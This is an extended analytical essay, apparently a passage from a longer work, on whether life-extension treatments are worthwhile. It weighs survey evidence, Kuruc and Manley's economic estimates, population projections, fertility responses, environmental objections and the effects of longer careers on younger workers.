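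A right to life does not depend on any ranking of worlds, so Lewis's examples are less damaging to Cutas and de Grey's argument. Duties do not depend on such a ranking either. Krister Bykvist suggests that parental duty explains why people feel drawn to save an existing child. This weakens the choice of Broome's couple as evidence about which outcome is better, but the choice could still be evidence about what people owe to one another. Doctors have special duties to their patients, and governments to their citizens, and those duties might support providing the cure even if the world would contain more welfare without it.

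A special duty is harder to extend to everyone now alive. McMahan thinks that counting coexistence alone as a special relationship leaves the idea with no content, and he points out that people alive today may later coexist with people not yet born. Longer lives would make this much more common. Someone who lived to 160, in a family that had children at 30, would know her great-great-grandchildren as adults.

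### What the British survey asked

Savulescu's survey of 198 members of the British public, conducted with Brian Earp and other colleagues, is the most direct evidence of how people weigh length of life against the number of people who live. He called the research unpublished in April 2025, and no full study seems to have appeared since. In his summary, he does not give the exact questions or say how the team recruited respondents.

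Even so, in two of the choices reported earlier, the longer lives were a third longer than the shorter ones, but respondents chose differently. While 69% preferred 2 million people living 100 years to 64 million living 75, only 36% preferred 2 million living 200 years to 8 million living 150. Between 2 million living 200 years and 64 million living 100, respondents split 52% to 48%. Extra years therefore seem to lose their appeal at some point, though three choices cannot show that the turning point is exactly 150 years.

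Respondents may also have pictured very old people as frail, since he does not mention health when he reports the options. Assumptions about health can change people's answers. In a survey cited in *Bridging expectations and science*, 79.7% of respondents wanted to live beyond 120 if they were sure to stay physically and mentally healthy. Without that assurance, 65.3% preferred to live only to 85.

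Other research suggests less public support for favouring long lives over numerous ones. In *Experimental estimation of preferences on population health ethics* (2026), 115 British adults divided scarce resources in ways that determined the health, and sometimes the existence, of two groups. Their preferences varied widely, but the largest share, 39.2%, maximised total welfare and set no critical level above zero. Participants in the experiments by Caviola and colleagues also thought it good to create happy people, which is neutral on a strict person-affecting view.

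One of the researchers behind those experiments warns in *The psychology of population ethics* against simply accepting such reactions. Most people have never thought about these questions, their answers depend on the framing, and they often change their minds after thinking more carefully. Savulescu does not treat a majority as proof either. He wants to adjust theories and public intuitions in light of each other until they fit together. Used in that way, the survey counts somewhat against the total view. A government can also use it to learn what its citizens might accept.

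The survey result Savulescu reports provides little evidence about whether living people come first. He was asking about the lives of future people, and the options he reports don't identify anyone as already alive. The 69% who chose the longer lives were therefore not protecting existing people from death, unless they imagined themselves or their families among the 2 million. To test whether people give priority to the living, researchers would have to ask whether someone already alive should get a second healthy century if it meant that another person would never be born.

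## The argument that later generations would be richer and healthier

So far the dispute has mostly been about who should live a given number of years. Longer healthy lives might also make those years better, because a society whose members stay healthy for longer has more workers for each person it supports. Kuruc and Manley estimate that delaying senescence by 20 years would raise income per person by at least half. Some of the extra income would go to people already alive when the treatment arrived, but much would go to people born afterwards.

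### More workers for each dependent

In their model, people stay healthy for 20 years longer, decline over the same number of years as now, and die at 100 instead of 80. Income per person, y, is total output divided by the population N:

**y = A × F(K, L) ÷ N**

L is the number of workers, K is capital (machines, buildings and so on), A is productivity, and F describes how capital and labour combine. Kuruc and Manley assume that doubling both K and L doubles output, just as a firm could double its production by building and staffing an identical second factory.

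A working life now lasts about 40 years. The treatment would extend it to 60, so the workforce would grow by 50%. They assume that capital would also grow by 50%, which would raise total output by 50%, while the population would grow by only 25%. They put the resulting rise in income per person at 25%, apparently by subtracting 25% from 50%. The correct figure is 20%, since 1.5 ÷ 1.25 = 1.2.

They consider their estimate conservative because people tend to be more productive late in their careers and retired people use most of a country's health care. Needing less of that care would free resources worth a low single-digit percentage of national income each year. For comparison, they cite standard projections in which climate change lowers income per person by less than 10%.

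The gain would arrive unevenly. Suppose the treatment works only on people who have not begun to decline, and births stay at 125 million a year. For the first 20 years, people who would have retired at 60 keep working, while those who have already retired die at 80 as before. After those 20 years, nobody is retired. The treated people then start to live past 80, and the population rises.

| | Before the treatment | 20 years after | 40 years after |
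|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 5 billion | 7.5 billion | 7.5 billion |
| Population | 10 billion | 10 billion | 12.5 billion |
| Income per person (100 before the treatment) | 100 | 150 | 120 |

People alive during the changeover would therefore do best, and those born a century later would have a smaller but permanent gain. That gain would still be 20% if births fell and the population stayed at 10 billion, because it depends only on the share of life that people spend working. Longer lives would raise that share further. If childhood and old age together still took 40 years, people who lived to 160 would work for 75% of their lives instead of 50%, and income per person would be 50% higher. However long people lived, income per person could never quite double this way.

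### Would people work the extra years?

If people worked for only 10 of the 20 added years, they would work for 50 years out of 100, which is half of their lives, as now, and the gain would disappear. If they still retired at 60, income per person would be 20% lower than without the treatment.

Better health seems to keep people at work. In tests of cognitive health, 70-year-olds in 2022 did as well as 53-year-olds had in 2000, according to the International Monetary Fund (IMF, 2025). Among people aged 50 and over, a decade's improvement in cognition was associated with a rise of about 20 percentage points in the likelihood of staying in the labour force, six more hours of work a week and 30% higher earnings. These are only associations, and people with demanding, well-paid jobs may have both sharper minds and more reason to stay. Retirement ages have also risen by far less than the 17-year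 improvement in cognitive health since 2000.

Park and Shin are fairly optimistic in *Global Aging and Growth*, finding that older populations often make up for labour shortages because more people work, particularly in countries with long life expectancy and well-educated workers. The American record is less encouraging. Aspen Economic Strategy Group's *Demographic Headwinds* (2026) reports that the share of the US population aged 20 to 64 fell from 60% in 2016 to 58% in 2024. Research described by the television station KEYT found that, between 1980 and 2010, each 10% increase in the share of Americans over 60 lowered output per person by 5.5%. Those people had aged without treatment, so the figure mainly indicates what would happen if a treatment for ageing lengthened lives but people did not work during the added years.

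Pension rules would have to change. Ringel, Ringel and Caplan (2025), in *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five*, point out that when the United States created Social Security in 1935, its retirement age of 65 was higher than the average life expectancy. They accept that the system would need redesigning, but expect the contributions of healthy older people to far outweigh the added costs. Some of those contributions, such as grandparents looking after children while the parents work, would not appear in national income.

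The higher income would also mean spending a smaller share of life in retirement. Someone who now spends 20 years growing up, 40 working and 20 retired is retired for a quarter of their life. If they worked for 60 years and lived to 100, that share would fall to a fifth. People might sensibly prefer to take part of the gain as free time. Measured income would then rise by less than 20%, but they would be no worse off.

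Kuruc and Manley also assume that the treatment postpones old age without lengthening it. Gems expects decelerated ageing, in which frailty would last longer too. If adult life grew from 60 years to 80, and work and retirement lengthened in proportion, people would work for about 53 years and be retired for about 27, and income per person would rise by 7% instead of 20%.

A shortage of capital is less of a worry. If nobody built factories or offices for the extra workers, the gain would shrink to about 5%, on the usual assumption that capital earns a third of national income. But in the example above the workforce grows by only about 2% a year for 20 years, which gives investors time to respond. Kuruc and Manley also cite evidence that people who expect to live longer give up more now for the future, so saving might rise.

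### Why a larger workforce might be more productive

The other half of Kuruc and Manley's estimate comes from scale effects, which make each person richer when there are more people. Some costs are fixed. A road from a village to the nearest city costs much the same to build whether a thousand people use it or ten thousand, so a larger population pays less per head. Ideas also produce scale effects, because using one does not use it up. Once somebody had discovered that a mixture of salt, sugar and water could prevent death from dehydration, every parent in the world could use the recipe. If more people have more ideas, everyone can benefit from them.

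Kuruc and Manley assume that income per person rises by 0.5% for every 1% increase in the workforce. A workforce 50% larger would then raise income per person by 25%. Combined with the corrected gain of 20% from having fewer dependents, this gives 1.2 × 1.25 = 1.5, so correcting the arithmetic doesn't change their total of 50%.

But the studies they rely on relate income to the size of the population, which in their model grows by only 25%. Births and migration usually increase the number of workers and the population together, so it is hard to tell from such studies which of the two matters. The number of workers is probably the better measure when the gain comes from new ideas, and the number of people when it comes from sharing the cost of a road. If only population matters, the scale effect is 12.5% and the total gain is 35%.

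### Refugees in postwar Germany

The best evidence they cite comes from a forced migration. After the Second World War, about 8 million ethnic Germans expelled from Eastern Europe arrived in West Germany and increased its population by about a fifth. In *Market Size and Spatial Growth*, the economist Michael Peters (2021) compared more than 500 counties. Some had almost doubled in population, while others had received hardly anyone. The refugees could not choose where to live, because the American and British military governments sent them wherever there was housing. Refugees and locals were similar in age and education.

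The assignment of refugees to counties was less random than Kuruc and Manley suggest when they call it near-random. Bombing had destroyed so much urban housing that refugees went mostly to rural counties with less industry and lower incomes. Peters allowed for this by comparing counties with similar population density, war damage and prewar economies. He found no difference in income per person in 1950 between counties with many refugees and those with few. By 1961, a county whose refugee share was 10 percentage points higher had an income per person about 5% to 6% higher, and more of its people worked in manufacturing. Using an economic model, he estimated that the refugees' arrival lowered income per person in the whole country by about 3% at first but raised it by about 12% after 25 years, or 0.6% for each 1% of added population.

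Ciccone and Nimczik (2024), in a comment also called *Market Size and Spatial Growth*, found a problem with the 1961 measurements. Peters had divided each county's output by an official German figure that adjusts the population for commuters. When they divided by the number of inhabitants instead, the effect was no longer statistically significant in most of their comparisons. But it was strong when they divided by the number of people working in the county, with output per worker 6% to 8% higher for every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of refugees. Peters (2024) replied that he had meant to measure output per worker, and that his results were essentially the same with their data.

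Output per worker is also the right measure for life extension, since Kuruc and Manley separately count the change in the share of people who work. More important for later generations, Ciccone and Nimczik also observe that by 1980 the estimated effect on output per worker had dropped to about 2% for every 10 percentage points of refugees and was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The advantage may have faded within about thirty years. They also reject a causal reading of Peters's back-up method, which used a county's distance from the refugees' homelands to predict how many refugees it received.

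Even if the effect in Germany lasted, a treatment used worldwide might not have the same effect. Rural counties that gained workers could industrialise using techniques that already existed elsewhere, whereas the world as a whole has to invent whatever it needs.

Eden and Kuruc (2023), in *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size*, approached the question for humanity as a whole. In their model more people produce more ideas but also have to share limited natural resources. They calibrated it, which means choosing its numbers to match real data, in this case partly data on research and development. By Kuruc and Manley's account, the effect through ideas is a rise in income of 0.3% to 0.5% for each 1% of added population. To judge how scarce resources are, the model uses the profits of those who own them, on the reasoning that land would be very expensive if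 the lack of it were holding the economy back. These profits are modest, so Eden and Kuruc conclude that more people would probably make the average person richer. (Kuruc (2026) likewise argues, in *The Environmental Benefits of Low Fertility and Population Decline are Overstated*, that a smaller population would help the environment far less than many people believe.)

Their conclusion is about small changes in population, but the treatment would increase population by a quarter. Using the lowest of these figures, 0.3% for each 1% increase in population, the scale effect of the treatment is 7.5% and the total gain in income is about 29%.

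### Richer dates and richer lives

Kuruc himself has since questioned whether scale effects make anyone's life better. In 1968 the economist Edmund Phelps wrote that he would not halve the past population, for fear of losing Mozart. Kuruc (2024) replies in *Population, Ideas, and the Speed of History* that with half as many births, the world would probably have waited twice as long for a Mozart. But only half as many people would have lived in each year of the wait, he argues, so the same number would have lived without his music.

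In one of Kuruc's examples, 20 billion people will ever live, each for 100 years, and a valuable invention takes a trillion years of human life to achieve. If 10 billion people live in each century, the invention comes after 100 years, so the first 10 billion never have it and the rest have it all their lives. If all 20 billion live at once, the invention comes after 50 years and everyone has it for half their life. Either way, people live a total of a trillion years without the invention and a trillion with it. A larger population makes people richer at any given date, but it also moves people to earlier dates, when they know less.

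This is a good reply to the claim that more births would enrich later generations. It has less force against longer lives, because these add working years without bringing anybody's birth forward. A child born a century after the workforce in the table reached its new size would inherit the ideas from 750 billion years of work done during that century, compared with 500 billion without the treatment. If births fell to keep the population at 10 billion, the figure would be 600 billion, still higher than without the treatment because people would spend more of their lives working. On Kuruc and Manley's assumption, a workforce 20% larger adds 10% to income, so the total gain at a fixed population would be 32% (1.2 × 1.1 = 1.32).

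More research does not always produce proportionally more ideas. Researchers alive at the same time may solve the same problem twice, and Kuruc notes that models of long-run growth usually assume some duplication. Researchers may also help one another or preserve knowledge that would otherwise be lost, and he knows of no strong evidence on which effect is larger. It is also uncertain whether people in their seventies would be as inventive as their younger colleagues.

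A larger population may also become less important for producing new ideas. Raiany Romanni, a bioethicist who promotes research on ageing, writes that machines may make any economic output that depends on unaided human brains obsolete. In that case, longer careers would add little to income, though people would value a healthy year as much as ever.

A larger workforce may speed up growth only temporarily. Peters's results fit models in which a larger population raises the level of productivity but not its long-run rate of growth. In these models, new ideas become harder to find, so an economy needs more and more researchers to keep growing at the same pace. The treatment would enlarge the workforce once, so growth would speed up while that happened and then return to roughly its earlier rate. If income per person would have grown by 1.5% a year anyway, a 50% gain would put every later generation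 about 27 years ahead, so someone in 2150 would have the income that people would otherwise have had in 2177. A 29% gain would put each generation about 17 years ahead.

### Putting a price on the added years

Kuruc and Manley count the value people place on the additional years as well as the higher income. Economists estimate that value from the choices people make about risk, such as how much extra pay they demand for dangerous work or how much they will pay for a safer car. In the United States, these estimates are about $100,000 to $150,000 for a year of healthy life, so twenty more years are worth $2 million to $3 million to each person. Spread over a life of 100 years, that is $20,000 to $30,000 a year, or 30% to 50% of what an average person consumes.

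Kuruc and Manley add this to the 50% rise in income and conclude that the treatment would be worth roughly as much as doubling everyone's income. Up to half of that benefit is the monetary value assigned to being alive, so incomes themselves would not double. If income rose by only 29%, the combined benefit would be worth about as much as a 60% to 80% rise in income.

They also estimate that bringing the treatment forward by one year would be worth $10 trillion to Americans, about half the size of the US economy in their calculation, without counting the value of the added years of life. The full effect would take decades to develop, but starting a year sooner would eventually give people one more year at the higher income. They count a dollar in the distant future as equal to a dollar now. If the gain took 40 years to arrive and a dollar lost 2% of its value each year, $10 trillion would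 shrink to about $4.5 trillion. Kuruc and Manley would resist that discount because they think people in the future matter as much as people alive today.

Other estimates of the value of longer, healthier lives are higher. In *All's well that ages well* (2021), Scott, Ellison and Sinclair calculated the total value, over many years, of slowing ageing in the United States. Adding one year to life expectancy would be worth $38 trillion, and adding ten years would be worth $367 trillion. Scott, in an article for the investment firm a16z, put the value of one added year at about $700 billion annually, more than 3% of US national income, and explained that the calculation does not predict what people will earn. It is therefore comparable only to the part of Kuruc and Manley's estimate that values the years themselves, which is between 1.5% and 2.5% of consumption for each year added. *International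 gains to achieving healthy longevity*, a later study of several countries by Scott, Ashwin and colleagues, estimated the value at 4% to 5% of national income.

Scott, Ellison and Sinclair also found that improving health in old age is currently worth more than lengthening life. But each further improvement in health is worth less than the one before unless people also live longer to enjoy it. Treatments for ageing are so valuable in their analysis because they improve health and lengthen life.

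Silver Linings, Romanni's online model, estimates economic output instead. Its main result, according to Fitt Insider (2026), is that slowing ageing by one year could add $408 billion a year to the US economy. That is a little over 1% of national output, and some of it would support the additional people still alive. *What is the Longevity Dividend?*, from the American Federation for Aging Research (AFAR), says the model drew on input from economists and hundreds of interviews with ageing researchers. AFAR has an obvious interest in a large number, though this one is smaller than Kuruc and Manley's.

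None of the valuations of added years subtracts the years that other people would have lived in place of those who live longer. This omission is reasonable if births stay the same. But if the planet is full and births fall to match, the total number of years lived stays the same, and on the total view the value of the added years cancels out. The only gain left is the improvement in the years themselves, including about 32% more income.

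That could still be enough to answer Singer. In the earlier illustration of his drug, the average year of life fell from 10 units of happiness to 9, so higher incomes would have to make the average year about a ninth happier to close the gap. Higher incomes might well do this for poor people, but money adds less to the lives of those who already have plenty. Singer's drug also does not restore youth. If people still worked only from 20 to 65, as many do now, the same 45 years of work would have to support a life of 150 years instead of 75, and income per person would fall by about half.

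## Whether longer lives would mean fewer births or a crowded planet

Singer and Lewis both object to life extension because they think someone else would otherwise have lived the added years. The planet may be able to support only a limited number of people, so that each survivor takes a place someone else would have had. Or people who expect to live longer may choose to have fewer children. If neither is true, the treatment takes no years from anyone and their objection does not apply, though crowding might then become the problem.

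### A population that does not age

The full planet in the earlier examples has 10 billion people of every age up to 80 and 125 million births a year. Imagine that ageing stops, nobody dies of anything else, and each couple has two children at 30. The 3.75 billion people under 30, who have yet to become parents, would then have 3.75 billion children. Every later generation would be the same size, so the population would grow by 3.75 billion every 30 years without end.

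With 1.5 children per couple, each generation is three-quarters the size of the last. After a first generation of one billion come 750 million, then about 560 million, and so on, and everyone who ever lives adds up to four times the first generation:

**1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 4**

For the planet of 10 billion, the results are:

| Children per couple | Population after 120 years | Eventual population |
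|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.5 billion | 13.8 billion |
| 1.5 | 17.7 billion | 21.3 billion |
| 1.75 | 20.9 billion | 36.3 billion |
| 2 | 25 billion | no limit |
| 3 | 55.7 billion | no limit |

Even with a cure for aging, accidents and infections would still kill people. The population would therefore rise for a long time and then fall if couples had fewer than two children on average. If births held at 125 million a year and people lived for 1,000 years on average, the population would level off at 125 billion.

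The life-extension advocate Max More, in *Overcoming Population Arguments to Living Longer*, argues that family size affects population growth far more than lifespan does. He compares a country where people live to 40 and families have five children with one where they live to 90 and have four. The first will grow faster in the long run, provided the children survive to have children of their own. He adds that longer lives don't change the exponential growth rate, only "the constant of the equation". He is right about the rate, but the constant can be large. In the earlier example, doubling the lifespan meant a population of 20 billion instead of 10 billion.

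More also quotes the demographer S. Jay Olshansky, who told the US President's Council on Bioethics in 2002 that if Americans stopped dying altogether, their population would grow more slowly than it did during the postwar baby boom. But by Olshansky's figures, it would still double in about half a century.

### Projections for Sweden and the world

Leonid Gavrilov and Natalia Gavrilova of the University of Chicago published the best-known projection in 2010. They chose Sweden, which had 9 million people in 2005, because its records were unusually detailed. The percentages below are the ones More gives.

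| Treatment | Change in population, 2005 to 2105 | Population in 2105 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −33% | 6 million |
| A tenth of people stop ageing at 60 | −28% | 6.5 million |
| A tenth at first, with another 1% joining each year | −13.5% | 7.8 million |
| Everyone stops ageing at 60 | +22% | 11 million |
| Everyone grows biologically younger from 60 | +22% | 11 million |
| Everyone grows biologically younger from 40 | +47% | 13.2 million |

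When everyone stops ageing at 60, half of men live past 134 and half of women past 180, yet after a century there are only 22% more Swedes than at the start. Advocates often cite this figure as proof that overpopulation is a false alarm. But without the treatment Sweden would have had 6 million people in 2105, so the treatment makes the population about 80% larger than it would have been. It looks harmless because it offsets a steep decline. (Sweden has in fact grown past 10 million, largely through immigration, so the comparison between scenarios is more useful than the forecast.)

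In *An Interview With Leonid Gavrilov And Natalia Gavrilova*, the two demographers explain that when women have fewer than two children on average, the population grows more and more slowly towards an upper limit, as in the table for a planet without ageing. When asked about the whole world, they say that it would need a separate study and that the answer would depend on future fertility.

The philosopher John K. Davis and the demographer Shahin Davoudpour made a more alarming projection. Davis reports in ORBITER's *The Ethical Conundrum of Life Extension* that a population of a billion people who live to 150 and have 1.5 children per woman would triple within 125 years. To keep the increase to a third, women would have to average half a child each.

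Both results follow if the starting billion belong to one generation that has not yet had children. At half a child per woman, each generation is a quarter the size of the last, and 1 ÷ (1 − 0.25) is 1.33. At 1.5 children, five generations alive together total 1 + 0.75 + 0.56 + 0.42 + 0.32 = 3.05 billion. But a real population includes many people who have finished having children, so it would grow by a smaller proportion. In the table for a planet without ageing, the population grew by 77% in 120 years at 1.5 children per woman, even though nobody died. Davis is also wrong that his population would stay at 3 billion indefinitely. Once the oldest generation reaches 150, each generation that dies is larger than the one being born, so the total shrinks by about a quarter every generation.

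The two have since revised their formula to include deaths from other causes. Davis (2023) argues in *Life Extension and Overpopulation* that a life expectancy of 120 would not add significantly to the population at the birth rates of rich countries, but that a life expectancy of 1,000 could cause severe overpopulation even if birth rates were very low. "Severe" seems too strong for the lowest rates, since the population of the planet without ageing grew by less than 40% with one child per couple, though it more than doubled with 1.5.

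Hughes, Kuhn and colleagues (2015) projected world population in *Opportunities and challenges of a world with negligible senescence*, using a large forecasting model that also covers the economy and energy. They assumed that treatments nearly eliminated death from most causes starting in 2020 and reached the whole world over twenty years. The population grew to 14.8 billion by 2100, against 10.1 billion in their base case, according to the conclusions quoted in Fight Aging!'s *A Demographic Model of a World with Negligible Senescence*. In this model, even a near-complete cure available to everyone made the population about 47% larger than in the base case.

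### A world that is already heading for decline

All these results depend on how the population would change without a treatment, and population forecasts have been falling. The United Nations forecasts a peak of 10.3 billion people in the 2080s, according to Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* (2026). In *Terra Incognita*, the economists Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) expect a much earlier and lower peak, of 9 billion in 2056. They think women worldwide now average about 2.2 children or fewer, the Chinese outlet Red Star News reported in *新研究* (2026). That may already be below replacement, because in countries where more people die young, women need more than 2.1 children to keep the population constant. The economists examined more than 200 countries and territories and found none where the decline in fertility had clearly ended.

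Few population forecasts extend beyond 2100, but one from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis runs to 2300. In its central scenario, described in *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026), women everywhere eventually average 1.75 children. The population peaks around 2080, is only 2.4% lower by 2100, and then falls to about 4.2 billion by 2300. Other scenarios give anything from 1 billion to more than 15 billion, mainly because they assume different birth rates.

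Moderately longer lives do not prevent such a decline. *Long-term population projections* (Spears, Vyas and colleagues, 2024) already assumes in its main results that life expectancy rises to 100 in every country after 2100. Once lifespans stop rising, a population whose women have too few children to replace themselves shrinks at a rate that depends only on births.

Kuruc and Manley's estimates for their 20-year treatment are consistent with this. They estimate that if everyone began taking it in 2050, the population would peak around 2100 instead of in 2086, the date in the UN projection they used. The full effect would come shortly after 2100, when the largest generations reached the end of their longer lives. They regard the extra people as a benefit because they expect the world to suffer from having too few people. If the treatment eventually added a quarter to Fernández-Villaverde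 and Norrick's peak, the world would have a little over 11 billion people, about 1 billion more than the UN expects without treatment.

In some countries, longer lives would do more than extra births to slow population decline over the next few decades. Bulgaria had 6.9 million people in 2021 and may have 5.5 million by 2050. *Investments in health and mortality reduction to address population decline* estimates that it would have 6.3 million in 2050 if it had Japan's low death rates, and 5.9 million if women there immediately began having enough children to replace themselves. At least 28 countries and territories fit this pattern. China does not, because its people already live fairly long and have very few children. Even in Bulgaria, the advantage of longer lives is temporary, because the people saved eventually die, while extra children would grow up to have children of their own.

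### Would people have fewer children?

Emanuele Ascani, who has written a series of posts on evaluating ageing research, argues in *Aging research and population ethics* that saving the old would not prevent births. He reasons that people now have fewer children as they become richer, so a shortage of resources cannot be what limits births, and a few more healthy old people would not lead anyone to have fewer children. If treatment also lengthened the fertile years, births might rise. In that case, Ascani points out, someone who values new lives has more reason to support the research than someone who is indifferent to them.

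The link between wealth and small families is well established worldwide. Women averaged about 5.3 children in 1963 and average about 2.2 now (James 2026). Lifespans rose greatly over the same period, but much of that gain came from saving children, and parents who expect their children to survive need fewer births to have the family they want. A cure for ageing would mostly save people who finished having children decades ago, so it may not reduce births in the same way.

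A better comparison is between countries where few children die. In the figures used for the Bulgarian projection, women average 1.58 children in Bulgaria and 1.60 in Australia. Yet men live about 15 years longer in Australia than in Bulgaria, and women about 10 years longer, though the pandemic had temporarily widened the gap. Hong Kong has some of the longest lives in the world and only 0.75 children per woman. Three places are too few to establish a rule, and they differ in much besides longevity. Still, if longer lives had a strong effect of their own on family size, Australia and Bulgaria would probably not have such similar birth rates.

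Nobody has observed people who expect to reach 150, and they might behave differently from people today. Fernández-Villaverde (2026), in *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It*, attributes falling births to modern life, which makes it easier to have no children and harder to have a third. A cure for aging could lower or raise birth rates. People who stayed healthy to 140 would have even less need for children to look after them. But twenty years of raising a family takes up a third of an adult life that ends at 80 and only a seventh of one that ends at 160, so parents would give up less of the other things they want to do.

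The biology is uncertain too. Menopause comes at around 50, and a drug that protected the heart and brain might not delay it. If it did, the change would most affect people who now put off having children until it is too late. They would have the children they wanted, and births would rise. Others might start a second family. If couples who average 1.5 children had one more at the age of 90, their average would rise to 2.5, which is enough to turn a shrinking population into a growing one.

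Postponing parenthood would instead reduce the number of births each year. Blackford pointed out that if couples had their two children at twice the usual age, annual births would halve even though families stayed the same size. This would be technically possible once fertile years lengthened, and people who are in no hurry often wait. Longer lives would then lead to fewer births through people's own choices, without any law or shortage of room, and Singer's and Lewis's comparisons would apply.

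Ascani also argues that the distant future can be left out of the calculation. He reasons that research today mainly makes the treatment arrive sooner, so the calculation depends on whether a lack of room limits births in this century or the next. But he also estimates that the people saved would live for about 1,000 years. Someone saved in 2100 could still be taking up room in 2900, when the planet might be full.

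### The environmental case

Environmental damage depends on how many people are alive and how much each consumes, whatever their ages. If births fell enough to offset longer lives, the population would stay the same size, and longer lives would not in themselves add to the damage. If births did not fall, the damage might grow, but longer-lived people would not be replacing anyone who would otherwise have been born. A critic therefore cannot fully rely on both the environmental objection and the replacement objection.

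Higher incomes make the environmental objection stronger. Kuruc and Manley expect 25% more people with incomes 50% higher, so the world would produce almost 90% more. Even with the lower estimate of a 29% rise in income, it would produce about 60% more. Unless technology reduced the harm done by each unit of output, the treatment would put far more pressure on the planet than the rise in population alone would.

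Kuruc and Manley reply that the extra people would arrive too late to matter much for climate change. If treatment began in 2050, the population would not be much larger until 2070 or 2080, when they expect the world to be close to carbon neutral. A larger and richer population could then help remove carbon dioxide from the air.

The reply holds up fairly well even if its assumptions are too optimistic. The world now emits about 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Suppose it still emitted 10 billion tonnes a year in 2080 and for a century afterwards. A population a quarter larger would add 2.5 billion tonnes a year, or 250 billion over the century. That is about six years of emissions at today's rate, and it would warm the planet by roughly a tenth of a degree. Higher incomes would add to this, but most of the warming would still come from emissions released before the treatment had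 much effect.

The argument about timing does not apply to land, water or wildlife, which people will go on using after emissions stop. On these, Kuruc and Manley appeal to the historical record. The biologist Paul Ehrlich declared in 1968 that the battle to feed humanity was already lost, but hunger fell as the population grew. He also lost a bet with the economist Julian Simon that the prices of certain minerals would rise. The area of farmland has peaked, and humpback whales have recovered. This record is good evidence against predictions of imminent famine, but weaker evidence about wild places and species, because nobody sells them and no price rises as they disappear.

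Some resources exist in a fixed amount, which limits how much people can use over time. If a mineral that people could not replace or recycle would support only a certain number of years of human life, years added now would leave fewer for the last generations, even if the planet never felt crowded. Lewis's argument requires only a limit of this kind. When the limit would matter, if ever, depends on substitutes that nobody can foresee and on whether humanity lasts long enough to use up the supply.

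### When longer lives would displace births

A treatment that adds 20 years would mostly slow a population decline, but a rough calculation shows that doubling lifespan could greatly increase the population. The calculation assumes that everyone can live to 160 from 2050 and that this has no effect on births. It also assumes that births fall from about 130 million a year now to 90 million by 2100, and then by 15% every 30 years, as they would with 1.75 children per woman. Ignoring early deaths, the population in 2150 would consist of everyone born since 1990, or about 17 billion people. It would drop back to 10 billion around 2250 and to 8 billion by 2300.

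If the planet could support 17 billion people decently, the treatment would displace nobody, and the world of 2300 would have about twice as many people as it would otherwise. If the limit were 10 billion, the population would exceed it for about two centuries. During that time, either people would live in worse conditions or births would have to fall further. Davis's proposal would lower births by making people choose between the treatment and having as many children as they like. The replacement arguments would then apply to the births that were prevented.

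The date of the treatment matters almost as much as its strength. If it arrived in 2150 instead of 2050, the same calculation gives a peak of between 11 and 12 billion, because the generations reaching old age by then would be smaller. The peak would be lower still if couples responded by having their children later, though the delayed or forgone births would be the parents' choice. If fertility instead recovered to two children per woman, births would stop falling, and a world of 160-year lives would settle at about twice the population of a world of 80-year lives.

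## Whether the long-lived would keep wealth, jobs and care from the young

Someone born a century after the treatment arrived might be far richer than people are now but still spend decades renting from older people, working for them and being outvoted by them. In Popular Science's *The Tricky Ethics Of Living Longer*, Nigel Cameron, who runs a technology-policy centre, predicts that property would pass to heirs later and less often. The philosopher Patrick Lin worries that there would be fewer job openings if fewer people retired.

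Higher average income would resolve only part of this worry. A richer society can produce more food, medicine and cars, and more houses where there is land to build on. But it can't produce more city centres, and only a tenth of people can be in the top tenth of anything. The economist Fred Hirsch called such things positional goods. Their price rises when everyone gets richer, because their supply can't grow. The total number of jobs can grow, but senior jobs are closer to positional goods.

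### Jobs for the young

Politicians have often treated the number of jobs as fixed. In 1981 the French prime minister, Pierre Mauroy, asked workers to retire at 55 so that their sons and daughters could have their jobs. Gruber, Milligan and Wise (2010) tested this idea in *Introduction and Summary*, the opening chapter of a study of twelve rich countries, by comparing employment at ages 55 to 64 with employment at ages 20 to 24. When older people's employment last began to recover, it rose by 8.1 percentage points on average, after adjustment for economic conditions, and youth employment rose by 4.7 points. Denmark introduced a generous early-retirement scheme in 1979. Employment among men aged 61 to 65 fell by almost 23 points between 1978 and 1983, but youth employment also fell, by about 4 points.

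Booms and recessions affect both age groups at once, and the Danish scheme began in the year of an oil shock, so these figures are weak evidence that older workers create jobs for the young. They are better evidence against Mauroy's view, because if every older worker who stayed on took a job from a young person, some sign of it should have appeared in twelve countries over several decades.

### Promotions and pay

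Studies of individual firms are less reassuring. In December 2011 Italy suddenly tightened its pension rules, and small differences in age or contributions decided how much longer people had to work. A man born in 1951 who had worked without a break since he was 23 could still retire that year, while one born in 1952 had to wait an extra four years and seven months. *Career Spillovers in Internal Labor Markets* (Bianchi, Bovini and colleagues, 2021) used these differences to compare private firms with 10 to 200 workers. For each extra year that workers near retirement had to stay, their younger colleagues' wage growth fell by 2.5% relative to its earlier rate. It fell by 8% in shrinking firms and hardly at all in expanding ones. Among these colleagues, those aged 55 or over lost the most, up to €2,951 over four years, compared with €718 for those under 55.

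Carta, D'Amuri and von Wachter (2020) studied the same reform in *Workforce aging, pension reforms, and firm outcomes* and found that firms with 10% more older workers employed 1.8% more young people. This conflicts with Bianchi and colleagues' finding that firms laid more people off, but it is consistent with slower promotion, since a firm can hire juniors and still have no senior post to offer them.

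The Netherlands is a more typical case, because the government announced its reform years ahead and raised the retirement age in small steps when unemployment was low. Ferrari, Kabátek and Morris (2023) found in *Longer Careers* that less hiring and shorter hours for coworkers offset more than 60% of the extra hours older employees worked. When one person retired six months later than they otherwise would have, coworkers lost a total of about €4,700, about a fifth of what that person gained. In Germany, where a reform kept older women at work longer, Badalyan found in *Crowded Career Ladders* that middle-aged colleagues just below them lost the most.

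The national and firm-level findings are compatible because a young person whom one firm doesn't hire can find work at another. Ferrari and colleagues point out that their own method would miss such moves. But the new job may well be worse. In *The Impact of the Retirement Slowdown on the US Youth Labor Market*, Mohnen (2025) compared local labour markets in the United States from 1980 to 2017. Where fewer people retired, youth employment did not change significantly, but fewer young people had high-skill jobs, more had low-skill ones, and their wages fell.

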